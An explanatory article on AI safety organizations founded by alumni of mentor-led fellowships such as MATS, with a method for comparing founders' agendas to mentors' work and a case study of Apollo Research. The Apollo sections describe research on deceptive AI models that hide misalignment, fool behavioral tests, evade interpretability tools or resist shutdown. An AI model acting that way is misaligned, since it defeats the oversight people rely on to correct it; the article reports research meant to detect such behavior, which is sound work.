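# AI safety organizations founded by alumni of mentor-led fellowships

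## Mentor-led fellowships, and continuing or leaving a mentor's line of work

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Many people enter the field through a mentor-led fellowship, in which they spend some months doing research under a named senior researcher, usually in that person's area of interest. The largest of these programs is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which began in late 2021 and runs in Berkeley and London. It has had 631 participants so far, according to its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Some of them have founded research organizations. The best known are Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models, and Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training.

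A new organization can continue a mentor's research with more people and money, or it can pursue a direction the mentor never took. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about what a fellow does during the program and applying a fixed standard of comparison.

### How a fellowship works

MATS divides each cohort into streams, each a group of fellows working under one mentor or set of mentors. *Autumn 2026*, MATS's page for a recent cohort, describes streams as "organized around a research agenda", so an applicant chooses a line of research along with a supervisor. The page compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

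For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS first asked applicants for their background, written answers and two references, and gave them a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the Empirical track, which covers hands-on machine-learning experiments, then took one or two standardized assessments of research taste and coding before choosing and ranking streams. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often interviewed applicants or set them a trial task, and ranked them. A matching process used both sets of rankings to decide the offers.

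Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of what a neural network computes internally), sets applicants a trial task of spending about ten hours on a small project and presenting their findings. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, described this in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2026. He said the latest cohort accepted 4 or 5% of those who filled in the first form, and about 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors.

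MATS also selects its mentors. Kidd said that it asks a committee of 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organizations to rate the applicants, then adds some picks for diversity. The committee strongly influences which research agendas fellows can join. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, and the cohort ran with 57 mentors and 98 fellows.

The main program usually lasts 12 weeks (10 for the autumn 2026 cohort) and takes 40 hours a week. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. They hand in a research plan around the midpoint and present a poster at a symposium at the end. They also have a research manager, a MATS staff member who checks in regularly, gives feedback on plans and helps when a project stalls. MATS says a research manager may also help with job applications or publishing a paper.

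Fellows are not employees; Kidd said they live on grants from a third party. In summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend for the 12 weeks and a $12,000 budget for compute, the processing power used to run experiments. It also covered housing, meals and travel. For the autumn cohort, MATS kept the stipend at the same monthly rate of $5,000 but doubled the compute budget to $8,000 a month. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the compute budget to as much as $16,000 a month on technical tracks. Fellows have to justify their compute spending with a concrete project, and Kidd said most use far less than the limit.

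About three quarters of fellows then continue into an extension, with another 6 to 12 months of funding and mentorship. Admission depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work from the first 12 weeks. MATS expects fellows to work "with high autonomy" by this stage, and estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the program. A founder who "did MATS" may therefore have spent as little as three months or as many as fifteen under a mentor.

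Mentors differ in how much of the project they decide. In the autumn 2026 list, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks write that they "will assign the project direction" and leave the tactics to the fellow. At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, the fellow and mentor choose a project together, based on the center's goals and the fellow's preferences. Mentors at the AI company Anthropic recruit jointly and pitch projects at the start of the program, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows try projects out for about a week before stating their preferences, and the mentor who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. One biosecurity mentor offers fellows "wide latitude", including to pursue ideas the mentor has not considered, as long as the mentor agrees.

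Kidd said that several fellows have entered interpretability streams with a theory of their own and pursued it there. Going by these descriptions, though, fellows more often work on a project from the mentor's list or close to it, and Kidd said that one use of the program is to help senior researchers staff their agendas. Because fellows are usually expected to stay within the mentor's agenda, the fellowship project is poor evidence of what a future founder would choose to work on. The agenda the founder publishes afterward is better evidence.

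Other programs vary in how closely they tie participants to a mentor's agenda. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, runs Astra, which resembles MATS. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the host organization pitches projects, and the fellow and mentor agree on one. The PIBBSS fellowship, whose parent organization is now called Principles of Intelligence, ties fellows less closely to a mentor's agenda because it recruits researchers from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary biology to work where their own field meets AI safety. PIBBSS works out the project and finds the mentor during the interviews. AI Safety Camp, a three-month online program, has no senior mentor in this sense, so it is not a mentor-led fellowship. Its project leads propose a project and pick their own team, and they can build on someone else's idea if they cite it.

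In August 2026 MATS also announced a Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers. One of its tracks, Incubation, is for people founding a new agenda or organization, and MATS discourages anyone hoping "to join or extend an existing research agenda" from applying to it. MATS, which runs the best-known mentor-led fellowship, evidently regards starting an agenda as a separate activity that needs more time than a fellowship gives.

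### Research agendas and research leads

A research agenda consists of a stated problem, a proposed way of attacking it and an ordered set of projects that follow from the two. An interest in a problem, or a single good paper on it, is not an agenda. One of the autumn 2026 streams at MATS, for example, addresses scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Its mentors propose to study scheming through experiments on the most capable current systems. The projects include measuring how far models seek the approval of whoever is checking them at the expense of what the developers wanted, deliberately building models that scheme so that researchers can study them, and looking for regularities in how misbehavior changes with scale. A fuller agenda would also include which of these has to come first and why.

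A research lead chooses the problems and directs the work of other researchers. In *FAQ*, a page of career advice, Rohin Shah (2021) similarly distinguishes research leads, who generate agendas, from research helpers, who carry out the projects that leads propose.

MATS's staff use a different vocabulary, drawn from 31 interviews with senior people in the field. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues distinguish Connectors, who link theory to experiment and start new lines of work; Iterators, who advance a line of work through fast, well-chosen experiments; and Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. They report that most small labs form around the vision of one Connector, who founds the lab to hire help with it.

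The terms "founder", "Connector" and "research lead" don't always describe the same person. In their examples of Iterators, yams and colleagues include Nanda and Ethan Perez of Anthropic, both of whom have mentored at MATS, where they pick problems and direct other people's work. Someone can lead research very well within an agenda that another person wrote. A founder who continues a mentor's work may therefore be as much of a research lead as one who abandons it, and calling the work a "continuation" is not a criticism.

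In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others. Organizations respond by looking for people who can already set an agenda and work without much oversight. Some interviewees said a three-month fellowship project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. The write-up includes no counts to support these impressions, but they come from people who hire fellows, and they are another reason to judge founders by what they published after the program.

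### The four-point test

The test takes the first agenda that a founder published for the new organization and sets it beside what the mentor had published by that date. It compares them on four points:

- the problem: what the researchers want to prevent or understand;
- the theory: the account of how models learn or behave that makes the approach look promising;
- the methods: what the researchers actually do, such as proving theorems, training small models or testing large ones;
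- the form of organization: a nonprofit institute, a company with clients, an academic group.

An agenda is a continuation of the mentor's work if it keeps the same problem, theory and methods, and a departure if it changes the problem or the theory. An agenda that changes only the methods is a mixed case.

The form of organization does not affect whether a founder is judged to have continued or left the mentor's line of work, since every founder changes the form in some way, if only by working outside the mentor's employer. It still belongs in the comparison because a company that audits other companies' models will end up with different projects from an institute of mathematicians, even if both start from the same concern.

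Suppose a mentor has published work on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, and has traced it partly to human raters who prefer answers that match their own views. (A 2023 paper that MATS features among its fellows' research reaches roughly this conclusion.) A founder who hires ten people to run similar experiments on newer models is continuing the mentor's work. A founder who accepts the explanation but looks for sycophancy in the network's internal activity is a mixed case. One who thinks the raters hardly matter, and that sycophancy comes from the text models are first trained on, has left the mentor's line of work, even though the problem is the same. A founder who drops sycophancy to work on data center security has also left it.

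The comparison relies on published, dated work from both mentors and founders because recollections of who thought of what are weak evidence, and both founders and fellowship programs have reasons to tell a flattering story. The cutoff date matters because a mentor who adopted the founder's idea two years later would make a departure look like a continuation. The founders of Apollo Research and Timaeus had the same mentor at MATS, Evan Hubinger, so the mentor's side of the comparison is nearly the same for both organizations.

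### Four hard cases

An alumnus may found an organization with someone who never took part in a fellowship and adopt that person's theory. Under the test, the organization's agenda should be recorded as a departure from the mentor's work, with the co-founder named as the source, and the alumnus should not be credited with having developed it independently. If both founders were fellows under different mentors, the agenda should be compared with both mentors' work.

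A founder may also have held the same idea as the mentor before the fellowship began. This is probably common, because applicants pick the streams that interest them and mentors pick the applicants they want. The test will still return "continuation", because the texts it compares match, but a blog post or thesis from before the fellowship would show that the founder did not get the idea there. Without such a document, the founder's own account is usually the only evidence.

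When a mentor has several agendas, it is too easy to classify a founder's work as a continuation. Anthropic's joint stream at MATS covers AI control (safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against its overseers), model internals, model welfare, security, and other topics, so almost any experimental agenda would match some part of it. The remedy is to compare the founder's agenda with the stream's agenda during the founder's cohort, and with the work of the primary mentor for the founder's project. A match with another part of the mentor's output still counts as a continuation, but a weaker one, and the matching part should be specified.

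Some organizations change course years after their founding. The first agenda still determines whether the founder counts as having continued or left the mentor's line of work, because by the time of later changes, new staff, funders and more capable models have also influenced the choice of problems. Later changes are still relevant to whether the founder is a research lead. A founder who inherits an agenda, sees that it has stopped producing results and writes a better one has shown the ability to lead research, only later.

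### Influence

The test cannot show who influenced whom. When a founder's agenda matches the mentor's published work, the founder may have learned it from the mentor, the mentor may have learned it from the founder, or both may have taken it from a third person. Fellows and mentors write papers together, so "what the mentor had published by then" can include the founder's own ideas. Anthropic's mentors say that projects in their stream usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author when fellows stay on to complete them. Joint papers should therefore be listed separately, and the mentor's work from before the fellowship is a better basis for comparison.

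In some cases there is hardly any earlier text to compare. In Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean recall that they first worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, began developing the scenario that became *AI 2027* there, and co-founded the AI Futures Project afterward. Comparing one partner's earlier publications with the joint result would give little evidence of whose idea it was.

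Founders who leave a mentor's line of work may also have been influenced by the fellowship. A mentor may have suggested the new direction in a weekly meeting, or argued against it so well that the fellow had to improve it. Fellows also learn from people other than their mentor. Fellows at MATS share an office, meals and housing with people from other streams, and those at the Alignment Research Center typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. A founder who picked up an idea over dinner from someone in another stream would count as having left the mentor's line of work, even though the idea came through the program.

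## Which organizations count as founded by alumni, and how many there are

MATS has named 14 organizations that its alumni founded or co-founded. *Apply to MATS 8.0!* (Kidd, 2025) lists 12 of them: Apollo Research, Athena, Atla, Cadenza Labs, Catalyze Impact, the Center for AI Policy, Contramont Research, Leap Labs, Luthien, PRISM Eval, Simplex and Timaeus. Later that year, MATS added Theorem and Workshop Labs in a call for applicants. MATS also reports that about 10% of its earlier alumni have founded something, which comes to roughly 30 people. It does not define its terms for either the list or the percentage.

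### What counts as alumni-founded

An organization counts as alumni-founded if it has its own staff or funding and at least one of its founders was earlier a fellow in a mentor-led fellowship. "Its own" means the organization can hire people and spend money without a parent institution deciding whether its work continues. Legal status is a poor guide to this. MATS, for example, had its own staff and program even when it was "an initiative supported by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative", as it still was in spring 2024. It is now an independent charity.

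An organization counts if at least one of its founders was a fellow before founding it. Mentoring doesn't count. PRISM Eval qualifies because its co-founder Quentin Feuillade-Montixi had been a fellow, not because Nico Miailhe, also of PRISM Eval, mentored at MATS in summer 2024. Fellowships other than MATS also count, so the AI Futures Project qualifies because of its founders' time at Astra.

An institute with eight founders counts as founded by alumni even if only one of them is an alumnus. This is generous, since the program didn't train the other seven. Readers can learn something about the fellowship from the label if the alumnus is the director and wrote the research agenda, but very little if the alumnus was the most junior founder. A stricter threshold, such as half the founders, would exclude the institute in both cases, so it is better to keep the low threshold and record who the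 alumnus was and what they did.

A person also counts as a founder, rather than an early employee, only if the organization, the program or the person says so. Poseidon Research does not meet this test for now. The MATS home page lists it beside the name of an alumnus, Robert Krzyzanowski, who may well have founded it, but the page does not call him its founder, and his MATS profile describes him as an independent researcher.

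A new team inside an existing institute is harder to classify. In spring 2023 Kidd listed "a MIRI team" with Leap Labs and Apollo Research among the organizations that alumni had founded. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that was working on AI risk long before MATS existed. It employs the team's staff and can end their work, so the team does not count here. This difference matters in practice. A commenter on MATS's retrospective on its winter 2023–24 cohort regretted that five alumni's research on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to pursue goals, did not continue at MIRI. One of the five was by then exploring technical governance with another alumna. At an independent organization, the founders would have made the decision to stop, or their funders would have forced it on them.

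The Center for AI Policy was an advocacy group that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety legislation. Thomas Larsen founded it after two MATS cohorts and a period at MIRI. It counts because the definition does not require research, but it had no research agenda to compare with a mentor's, and running a lobbying group is not evidence that someone can direct research. The same is true of Athena, a mentorship program for women in AI safety research, and Catalyze Impact, an accelerator for new AI safety organizations. Excluding these three reduces MATS's count from 14 organizations to 11.

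Companies that sell a product also count, as long as the product or the research behind it is meant to make AI safer or more secure. People disagree about how to apply that condition. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 essay by a leader of MATS, names Theorem among the venture-backed AI security start-ups launched that year and urges the field to produce more founders. One critic replied that the usual result would be companies selling "vaguely safety-adjacent" training environments to the big AI developers, which would probably make things worse. The MATS leader knew of only two such companies that had come out of the AI safety community, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Neither is on MATS's lists, so the dispute doesn't change the count, but a critic could accept every name on a list of founders and still reject the total as a measure of safety work.

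### The 10% figure

Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, MATS published its figure in several versions:

- In the autumn 2025 call for applicants, 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 had MATS's description of founders, having "co-founded active AI safety/security start-ups".
- In a fundraising appeal for 2026, Kidd wrote that 10% of pre-2025 alumni had "founded AI safety orgs or teams".
- In the call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS dropped the date limit. Around 10% of alumni had co-founded start-ups, and the total just before that was 446 fellows.
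- In the notice for the autumn 2026 cohort, MATS went back to pre-2025 alumni and active start-ups, although it had by then trained more than 500 people.

The wording changes both the group that MATS takes 10% of and the kind of founding that it counts.

MATS does not give the number of pre-2025 alumni next to the percentage, but its other figures suggest about 300. It had supported 213 fellows by spring 2024, apparently across its first five cohorts. Its survey of alumni from the first four received 72 replies, a 46% response rate, which implies about 157 people, and its *Winter 2024* gives 63 fellows for the fifth. Together these make 220, and a few people attending twice would explain the excess over 213. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, Kidd put the summer 2024 cohort at 90. Adding 90 to 213 gives 303, though some people may again be counted twice.

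Ten percent of 300 is 30 founders. The table shows what happens to that number, and to the percentage, when the group grows.

| Group | People | Founders, if the share is 10% | Share, if there are 30 founders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alumni who finished before 2025 | about 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Fellows up to late 2025 | 446 | 45 | 6.7% |
| Participants up to late 2026 | 631 | 63 | 4.8% |

Dropping the words "before 2025" therefore adds about 15 founders. The broader claim is true only if about 15 of the roughly 145 people who first joined in 2025 started a company within months. This is possible, but the later return to "before 2025" suggests that whoever wrote the summer 2026 call just left the limit out. The 4.8% in the last row is equally misleading in the other direction, because many of the 631 have only just finished and have had no time to found anything.

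The count of people who founded "orgs or teams" should include everyone who co-founded an "active start-up", plus the founders of closed organizations and of teams like the one at MIRI. Yet both versions give 10%. In a group of 300, adding just Larsen and one founder of the MIRI team would raise an exact 10% to 10.7%, which rounds to 11%. The 10% is probably a loose figure. If MATS rounded to the nearest five points, it could represent anywhere from 23 to 37 founders.

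"Start-up" is a loose word here as well, since MATS's examples include Timaeus, which it describes elsewhere as a research organization.

None of these statements lists all the founders, so outsiders can't check the count. The 2024 survey could not have produced a reliable count, because more than half of the alumni did not reply. One respondent described co-founding a for-profit AI safety company with a product, and several mentioned starting research organizations. MATS said at the time that it was separately tracing where each alumnus had ended up, which is a much better basis for a percentage. Its late 2025 survey drew 123 replies, and MATS warns in its analysis that these came disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni.

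### From people to organizations

Thirty founders could have created 30 organizations or ten, depending on how many worked together. Three alumni who start an institute together add a percentage point to the share of founders but only one entry to the list of organizations. Several alumni seem to have founded Apollo Research together. In MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn says the program let "many of us" get to know one another's work before committing to anything. One person can also found more than one organization, as Feuillade-Montixi is doing. He co-founded PRISM Eval and is now founding a second company, WeaveMind.

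Thirty people would have founded 15 organizations if each organization had an average of two alumni founders, or 20 if the average were 1.5. MATS has named 14 organizations, at least one of which appears to have closed. If the other 13 are all active and there are no more, they have an average of 2.3 alumni founders. That is plausible for start-ups, but there could also be several unnamed organizations, since MATS ends its shorter lists with "and more". WeaveMind and the AI Futures Project bring the number of identifiable alumni-founded organizations to 16, including closed ones. This is a minimum because other fellowships publish less about their alumni than MATS does.

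The next table covers the best-documented of these, along with Poseidon Research. A dash marks a detail missing from MATS's lists and profiles. "Existed by" gives the latest possible founding date, since MATS rarely states the actual one.

| Organization | Alumni founder | Cohort and mentor | Existed by | Kind of work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn | Winter 2022–23, Evan Hubinger | Spring 2023 | Research on deceptive AI | Active in 2026; Hobbhahn is chief executive |
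| Timaeus | Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2022–23 and extension, Evan Hubinger | Spring 2024 | Research on how networks develop in training | Active in 2026; Hoogland is executive director |
| Leap Labs | Jessica Rumbelow | – | Spring 2023 | Interpretability | Active in autumn 2025; its former chief scientist has left |
| Center for AI Policy | Thomas Larsen | Summer 2022, John Wentworth; winter 2022–23, Nate Soares | Spring 2024 | Advocacy | Apparently closed; Larsen left earlier |
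| PRISM Eval | Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | – | Spring 2024 | Automated attempts to make models misbehave | Feuillade-Montixi has moved on; company's status unclear |
| Cadenza Labs | – | – | Spring 2024 | Research | Listed in March 2025; later status unclear |
| Simplex | – | – | March 2025 | Research | Listed around the start of 2026 |
| Atla | – | – | March 2025 | Start-up | Active in autumn 2025 |
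| Theorem | – | – | Autumn 2025 | AI security company | Active in autumn 2025; listed again around the start of 2026 |
| Workshop Labs | – | – | Autumn 2025 | Start-up | Active in autumn 2025; listed again around the start of 2026 |
| Poseidon Research | Unconfirmed | – | 2026 | Research | Not confirmed as alumni-founded |

For most rows, the only evidence that the organization is still active is that MATS named it in an advertisement about a year ago. Even the profiles on the current home page can be out of date. Hobbhahn's still describes Apollo as "new" more than three years after it started.

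The four-point test needs a founder, a mentor and a date, but MATS's own profiles name a mentor for only three of the founders in the table. One of those three founded an advocacy group, so the profiles establish founder-mentor pairings for only two research organizations, Apollo and Timaeus.

Founders also cluster by cohort. Four of the six organizations that MATS listed in spring 2024 have founders from the winter 2022–23 cohort of 58 fellows: Hobbhahn, Hoogland, Larsen and the MATS research manager who founded Athena. The six cohorts therefore probably varied widely around their 10% average. Four founders are too few to tell whether the winter cohort had unusual people, unusually good mentors or good timing.

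### Closures and departures

The Center for AI Policy is the clearest case of an organization that appears to have closed. MATS describes its lobbying in the past tense. Larsen now works at the AI Futures Project, and Jason Green-Lowe, who led the center later, is a research manager at MATS. When MATS counts only active organizations, a founder whose organization closes drops out of the numerator but stays in the denominator. The percentage would be the same if 30 alumni had founded organizations that all survived, or if 60 had and half of their organizations failed. Someone deciding whether to fund the next alumni-founded organization would want to know the failure rate, which this percentage doesn't show.

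Following a fixed list forward avoids this problem. In spring 2024 MATS listed six organizations: Apollo Research, Athena, Cadenza Labs, the Center for AI Policy, Leap Labs and Timaeus. In autumn 2025, about a year and a half later, it published a shorter list that named three of them, Apollo, Leap Labs and Timaeus, as active. The Center for AI Policy appears to have closed. Athena and Cadenza Labs were still on the March 2025 list, and their absence from the autumn list doesn't show that they closed. At least half of the six therefore survived that year and a half. Even this overstates survival from founding, since an organization that opened and closed before spring 2024 would not be on the first list.

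Calculating a proper survival rate requires the founding and closing year of every organization, including those that failed quickly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) has columns for both in its table of AI safety organizations, and uses data that Kidd supplied. If the table also had a column for alumni founders, it could be used to calculate the survival rate of alumni-founded organizations.

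A founder's departure is harder to see than an organization's closure, because the organization can carry on and "co-founded active start-ups" still describes the founder correctly. Feuillade-Montixi has left PRISM Eval, but he belongs in the count if it is still operating. If it has closed, he probably still belongs because of WeaveMind. A count of people is therefore steadier than a count of organizations, but it hides more turnover. It also gives a two-person project the same weight as Apollo.

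MATS's figures for future cohorts will need separate treatment. In autumn 2026, it opened a track for would-be founders. MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* describes a ten-week program in which fellows build and launch "something new" with guidance from people who have run organizations. That cohort's main program was due to end on December 4, 2026. Many of these fellows will be founders because MATS selected them for that purpose, so adding them to the 10% would raise it without showing anything about research mentorship. Most also fall outside the definition used here, because they are launching organizations during the program instead of doing research under a mentor and founding one afterward.

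## Apollo Research and the study of deceptive AI

Apollo Research, a London organization formed to test AI models for deception, announced its launch on May 29, 2023. Its director, Marius Hobbhahn, had spent the winter at MATS under Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had already written several posts about deceptive models and how to detect them.

### The starting team

Apollo listed eight "starting members" without saying which of them were founders. They were Hobbhahn, Lee Sharkey (research and strategy lead), Chris Akin (chief operating officer), Dan Braun (lead engineer), Lucius Bushnaq, Mikita Balesni, Jérémy Scheurer and Beren Millidge. Millidge soon left for another opportunity. Apollo said many of the team had worked together before. Hobbhahn credits MATS with making the organization possible.

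Hobbhahn had a PhD in machine learning and had done independent alignment research. His MATS profile lists posts on interpretability from the fellowship but no work on deception. One of the posts is about double descent, in which a model's errors fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows.

Sharkey brought interpretability research on superposition that he had begun before Apollo existed. Superposition is the apparent tendency of neural networks to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons, which makes a network hard to understand one neuron at a time. Sharkey had published an interim report on separating the concepts, an early use of sparse autoencoders. Tristan Hume, one of Apollo's first donors, wrote that Sharkey's and Hobbhahn's publications had contributed significantly to Anthropic's work on the same problem.

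Apollo's recorded ties to Owain Evans, another MATS mentor, date from after the founding. Apollo Research (2024) reported that in its first year it helped researchers from Evans's group build a test of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. Evans had become an official advisor by April 2024. The founding announcement does not mention him, so Hubinger's work is what matters for the comparison.

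### The first agenda

Apollo defined a deceptive model as one that "outwardly seems aligned but is in fact misaligned" and conceals this from its overseers. The team thought detecting deception would help with many other problems. Researchers could find out whether an attempt to align a model had worked, lawmakers would have concrete failures to examine, and AI companies would learn whether their models were deceptive before releasing them.

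Apollo split its work in two because it judged interpretability too immature to use on the most capable models. One group would test models' behavior and the other would do basic research on interpretability. Apollo planned to combine the two later into a single set of evaluations.

The behavioral group planned to break deception into components and test for each one. To deceive strategically, a model needs goals, the ability to reason about how to reach them, and situational awareness. Testing for these separately is safer than testing for deception as a whole. Apollo compared this approach to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one.

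In a reply beneath the announcement, Apollo described the planned sequence of this work. Researchers would first look for the components of deception while giving the model a lot of help, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Then they would look for more general deceptive abilities and gradually withdraw the help to see whether the model still deceived. Next, they would study which training methods make models more deceptive. Finally, they would use the results to reduce the chance that companies deploy deceptive models.

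The interpretability group was working on a new method, which Apollo had not yet described, and continuing existing work on superposition. It planned to scale up the experiments quickly and drop whatever failed. It also wanted to test interpretability tools on problems with known answers, such as finding a backdoor, a hidden behavior deliberately trained into a model.

Apollo wanted to use all this as an outside auditor of AI companies. It expected sufficiently capable models to be able to "fool all behavioral evaluations", so auditors would eventually need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internals. It also promised that if its best tools proved inadequate, it would say so publicly and argue against developing and deploying potentially dangerous models.

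ARC Evals (now METR) was already testing models for dangerous abilities. Apollo said ARC Evals covered a wider range of these abilities, including self-replication, but relied mostly on behavioral tests. Apollo chose a narrower subject and planned to study models' internals from the start.

### Hubinger's earlier posts

Hubinger's subject was deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while holding others. In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he said he thought most of the existential risk from AI came from this. He gave the talk to MATS fellows, among others, before Hobbhahn's cohort.

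In September 2022, in *Monitoring for deceptive alignment*, Hubinger asked DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to commit to looking for deceptive alignment in their models and to run experiments that might predict when it would arise. He did not ask them to make the commitment public, share their findings or use any particular method.

Hubinger's case depended on deceptive models becoming detectable before they became dangerous. He was less confident of this than of the danger itself, but he expected some early deceptive models to be easy to catch. A model might, for example, misbehave at the first apparent opportunity or be unable to hide its reasoning. If no such model turned up, researchers could still look for precursors, such as a model that resists shutdown because it could not do its job if switched off.

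Hubinger described two ways to get evidence of deception. Researchers could make oversight look lax and see whether the model's behavior changed, or they could use interpretability tools to find the deception inside the model before it did anything wrong. He preferred interpretability, since a capable model might recognize the test, but he warned that good enough tools might never be developed. For language models, he suggested prompting the model to reason in writing as a partial substitute.

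His *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, also from 2022, explains why the tools would be so hard to build. Hubinger arranged the problems of interpretability into eight levels. At the lowest, researchers can work out what particular parts of a trained network do. Higher up, they can answer questions about the whole network, such as whether it contains a certain piece of knowledge. Higher levels also require researchers to understand how training produced what they see, and to have tools that stay accurate after developers have trained a model to satisfy them. At the top two levels, the tools have to work on a model that is trying to evade them.

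A deceptive model may misbehave only in situations that its developers can't simulate, so they would have to understand the whole network to rule out deception. If they understood only some parts, the deception could be in the others. Hubinger nevertheless considered work at the lowest level the most tractable available and necessary for everything above it.

In March 2023, two and a half months before Apollo's announcement, Hubinger applied this to the tests AI companies had begun to adopt. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, he approved of behavioral tests for measuring what a model can do, but had a "pretty fundamental concern" about using them to judge whether it is aligned. He restated the point in a later post, *When can we trust model evaluations?*, writing that judging alignment would probably require understanding how the model works.

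### Continuation or departure

The four-point test gives a fairly clear result for Apollo:

| Point | Hubinger's posts, 2022–23 | Apollo's announcement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Models that act aligned in training to serve some other goal | Models that seem aligned, are not, and hide it |
| Theory | A capable model may see through behavioral tests, but precursors should appear earlier | Capable models will fool behavioral tests, but components of deception are testable now |
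| Methods | Tests under apparently lax oversight, tests for precursors, interpretability | Tests for components of deception, fine-tuning, interpretability |
| Form of organization | Teams inside the large AI companies | An outside auditor |

Apollo's agenda continues Hubinger's work, keeping the same problem, theory and methods. Its definition of deception is a little wider than Hubinger's, which covers only models that are gaming their training. The larger difference is that Apollo was more optimistic. It called detecting deception in real models "the most important and tractable step", whereas Hubinger thought it would be extremely difficult to build interpretability tools that could withstand a deceptive model. One reader asked Apollo why it considered the step so tractable. But Hubinger also expected some deceptive models to be easy to catch, so the two share a theory and disagree about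 how likely detection is to succeed.

Part of the interpretability work came from Sharkey. His superposition research belongs at the lowest level of Hubinger's tech tree, the level Hubinger most wanted people to work on, so it doesn't change the result. Sharkey's 2024 research agenda, *Sparsify*, links to the tech tree post. Still, it would be wrong to credit Hubinger or the fellowship with this part of Apollo's program.

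The March 2023 post is weaker evidence than the other two because Hubinger wrote it after he had begun mentoring Hobbhahn, and it could reflect their conversations. The conclusion would be the same without it, because by September 2022 Hubinger had already written publicly about the problem, the search for precursors, and the pairing of behavioral tests with interpretability.

### Hubinger's grant and the early funding

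Hubinger compared the agendas himself when he helped to fund Apollo. In mid-2023 the organization used Manifund, a website where individual grantmakers choose projects and explain their choices, to seek money for three more researchers. Hubinger wrote beneath the application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists*, that his ideal agenda for a new alignment organization "would be pretty close to what Apollo has settled on". He linked to his posts on monitoring, the tech tree and understanding-based evaluations, and said he was especially excited about combining deception evaluations with interpretability.

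He gave $100,000 of a joint $300,000 grant with Hume, and declared a conflict of interest because Hobbhahn had been his mentee. That relationship and the need to justify the grant gave him reasons to speak well of Apollo. His comparison is still useful because the posts he pointed to were already public, and they do match.

Hubinger's main reservations were that Apollo might grow too fast and that a small lab might struggle to get access to the most advanced models, which would slow its work substantially. The lack of access would worry him most if Apollo attracted people who would otherwise work on safety inside the large companies, where access is easier.

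Most of Apollo's early money came from Open Philanthropy, whose *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023. Apollo had also received about $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and less than $200,000 from others, so Open Philanthropy's share was about 70% of roughly $2.2 million, before the Manifund grant. This was enough to pay the existing team for about a year. Apollo thought it could productively spend $5 to 7 million in its first year and $10 to 20 million in its second. It pointed out that Redwood Research, another safety lab, had started with $10 million.

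Several commenters on Manifund shared Hubinger's concern about growth. Apollo replied that it had enough ideas but too few people to run experiments. It added that several of its staff had supervised others before and that it could stop hiring if problems appeared. It expected to have 15 to 30 people by June 2024 if it could raise the money.

Apollo had 15 employees in May 2024, up from seven about eight months earlier, which was at the slow end of its own forecast. It reported that new employees usually contributed to its main projects within a week or two and that spending had stayed within 2% of budget for two quarters. It complained of too little money rather than too many people. Fundraising took up much of its leaders' time, and some candidates took industry jobs because Apollo could not make firm offers quickly enough or match the salaries. This is Apollo's own account, but the account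 is frank about other failures. By summer 2026 the staff had grown to more than 35. There is little sign that Hubinger's worry about hiring came true, although Apollo did overreach in its research.

### The end of the interpretability team

Apollo kept its interpretability research private for the first six months because it feared that publishing might speed up AI capabilities. It later said that the lack of outside feedback had been a bigger drawback than it expected, and was unsure whether the decision had been right.

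By May 2024 the team had published three papers. One improved the training of sparse autoencoders. The other two presented a new framework for interpretability and a method built on it. The framework uses the fact that many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behavior. The method gave mostly negative results. Apollo had tried to invent both together in about nine months, which made it hard to check either, and had moved to large models before the method was reliable on small ones. It still considered the framework useful.

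Apollo then planned to try looking inside models to detect weak forms of deception. Longterm Wiki's copy of its research page lists *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity. Such work could have joined the two halves of the original agenda. The copy also lists a paper on breaking a network's parameters into separate mechanisms, which is more basic interpretability research.

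By summer 2026, Apollo Research's staff page had no interpretability group. Only Hobbhahn, Akin and Scheurer remained of the eight starting members, and Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq had left. Apollo does not say there why the interpretability team ended or where its members went.

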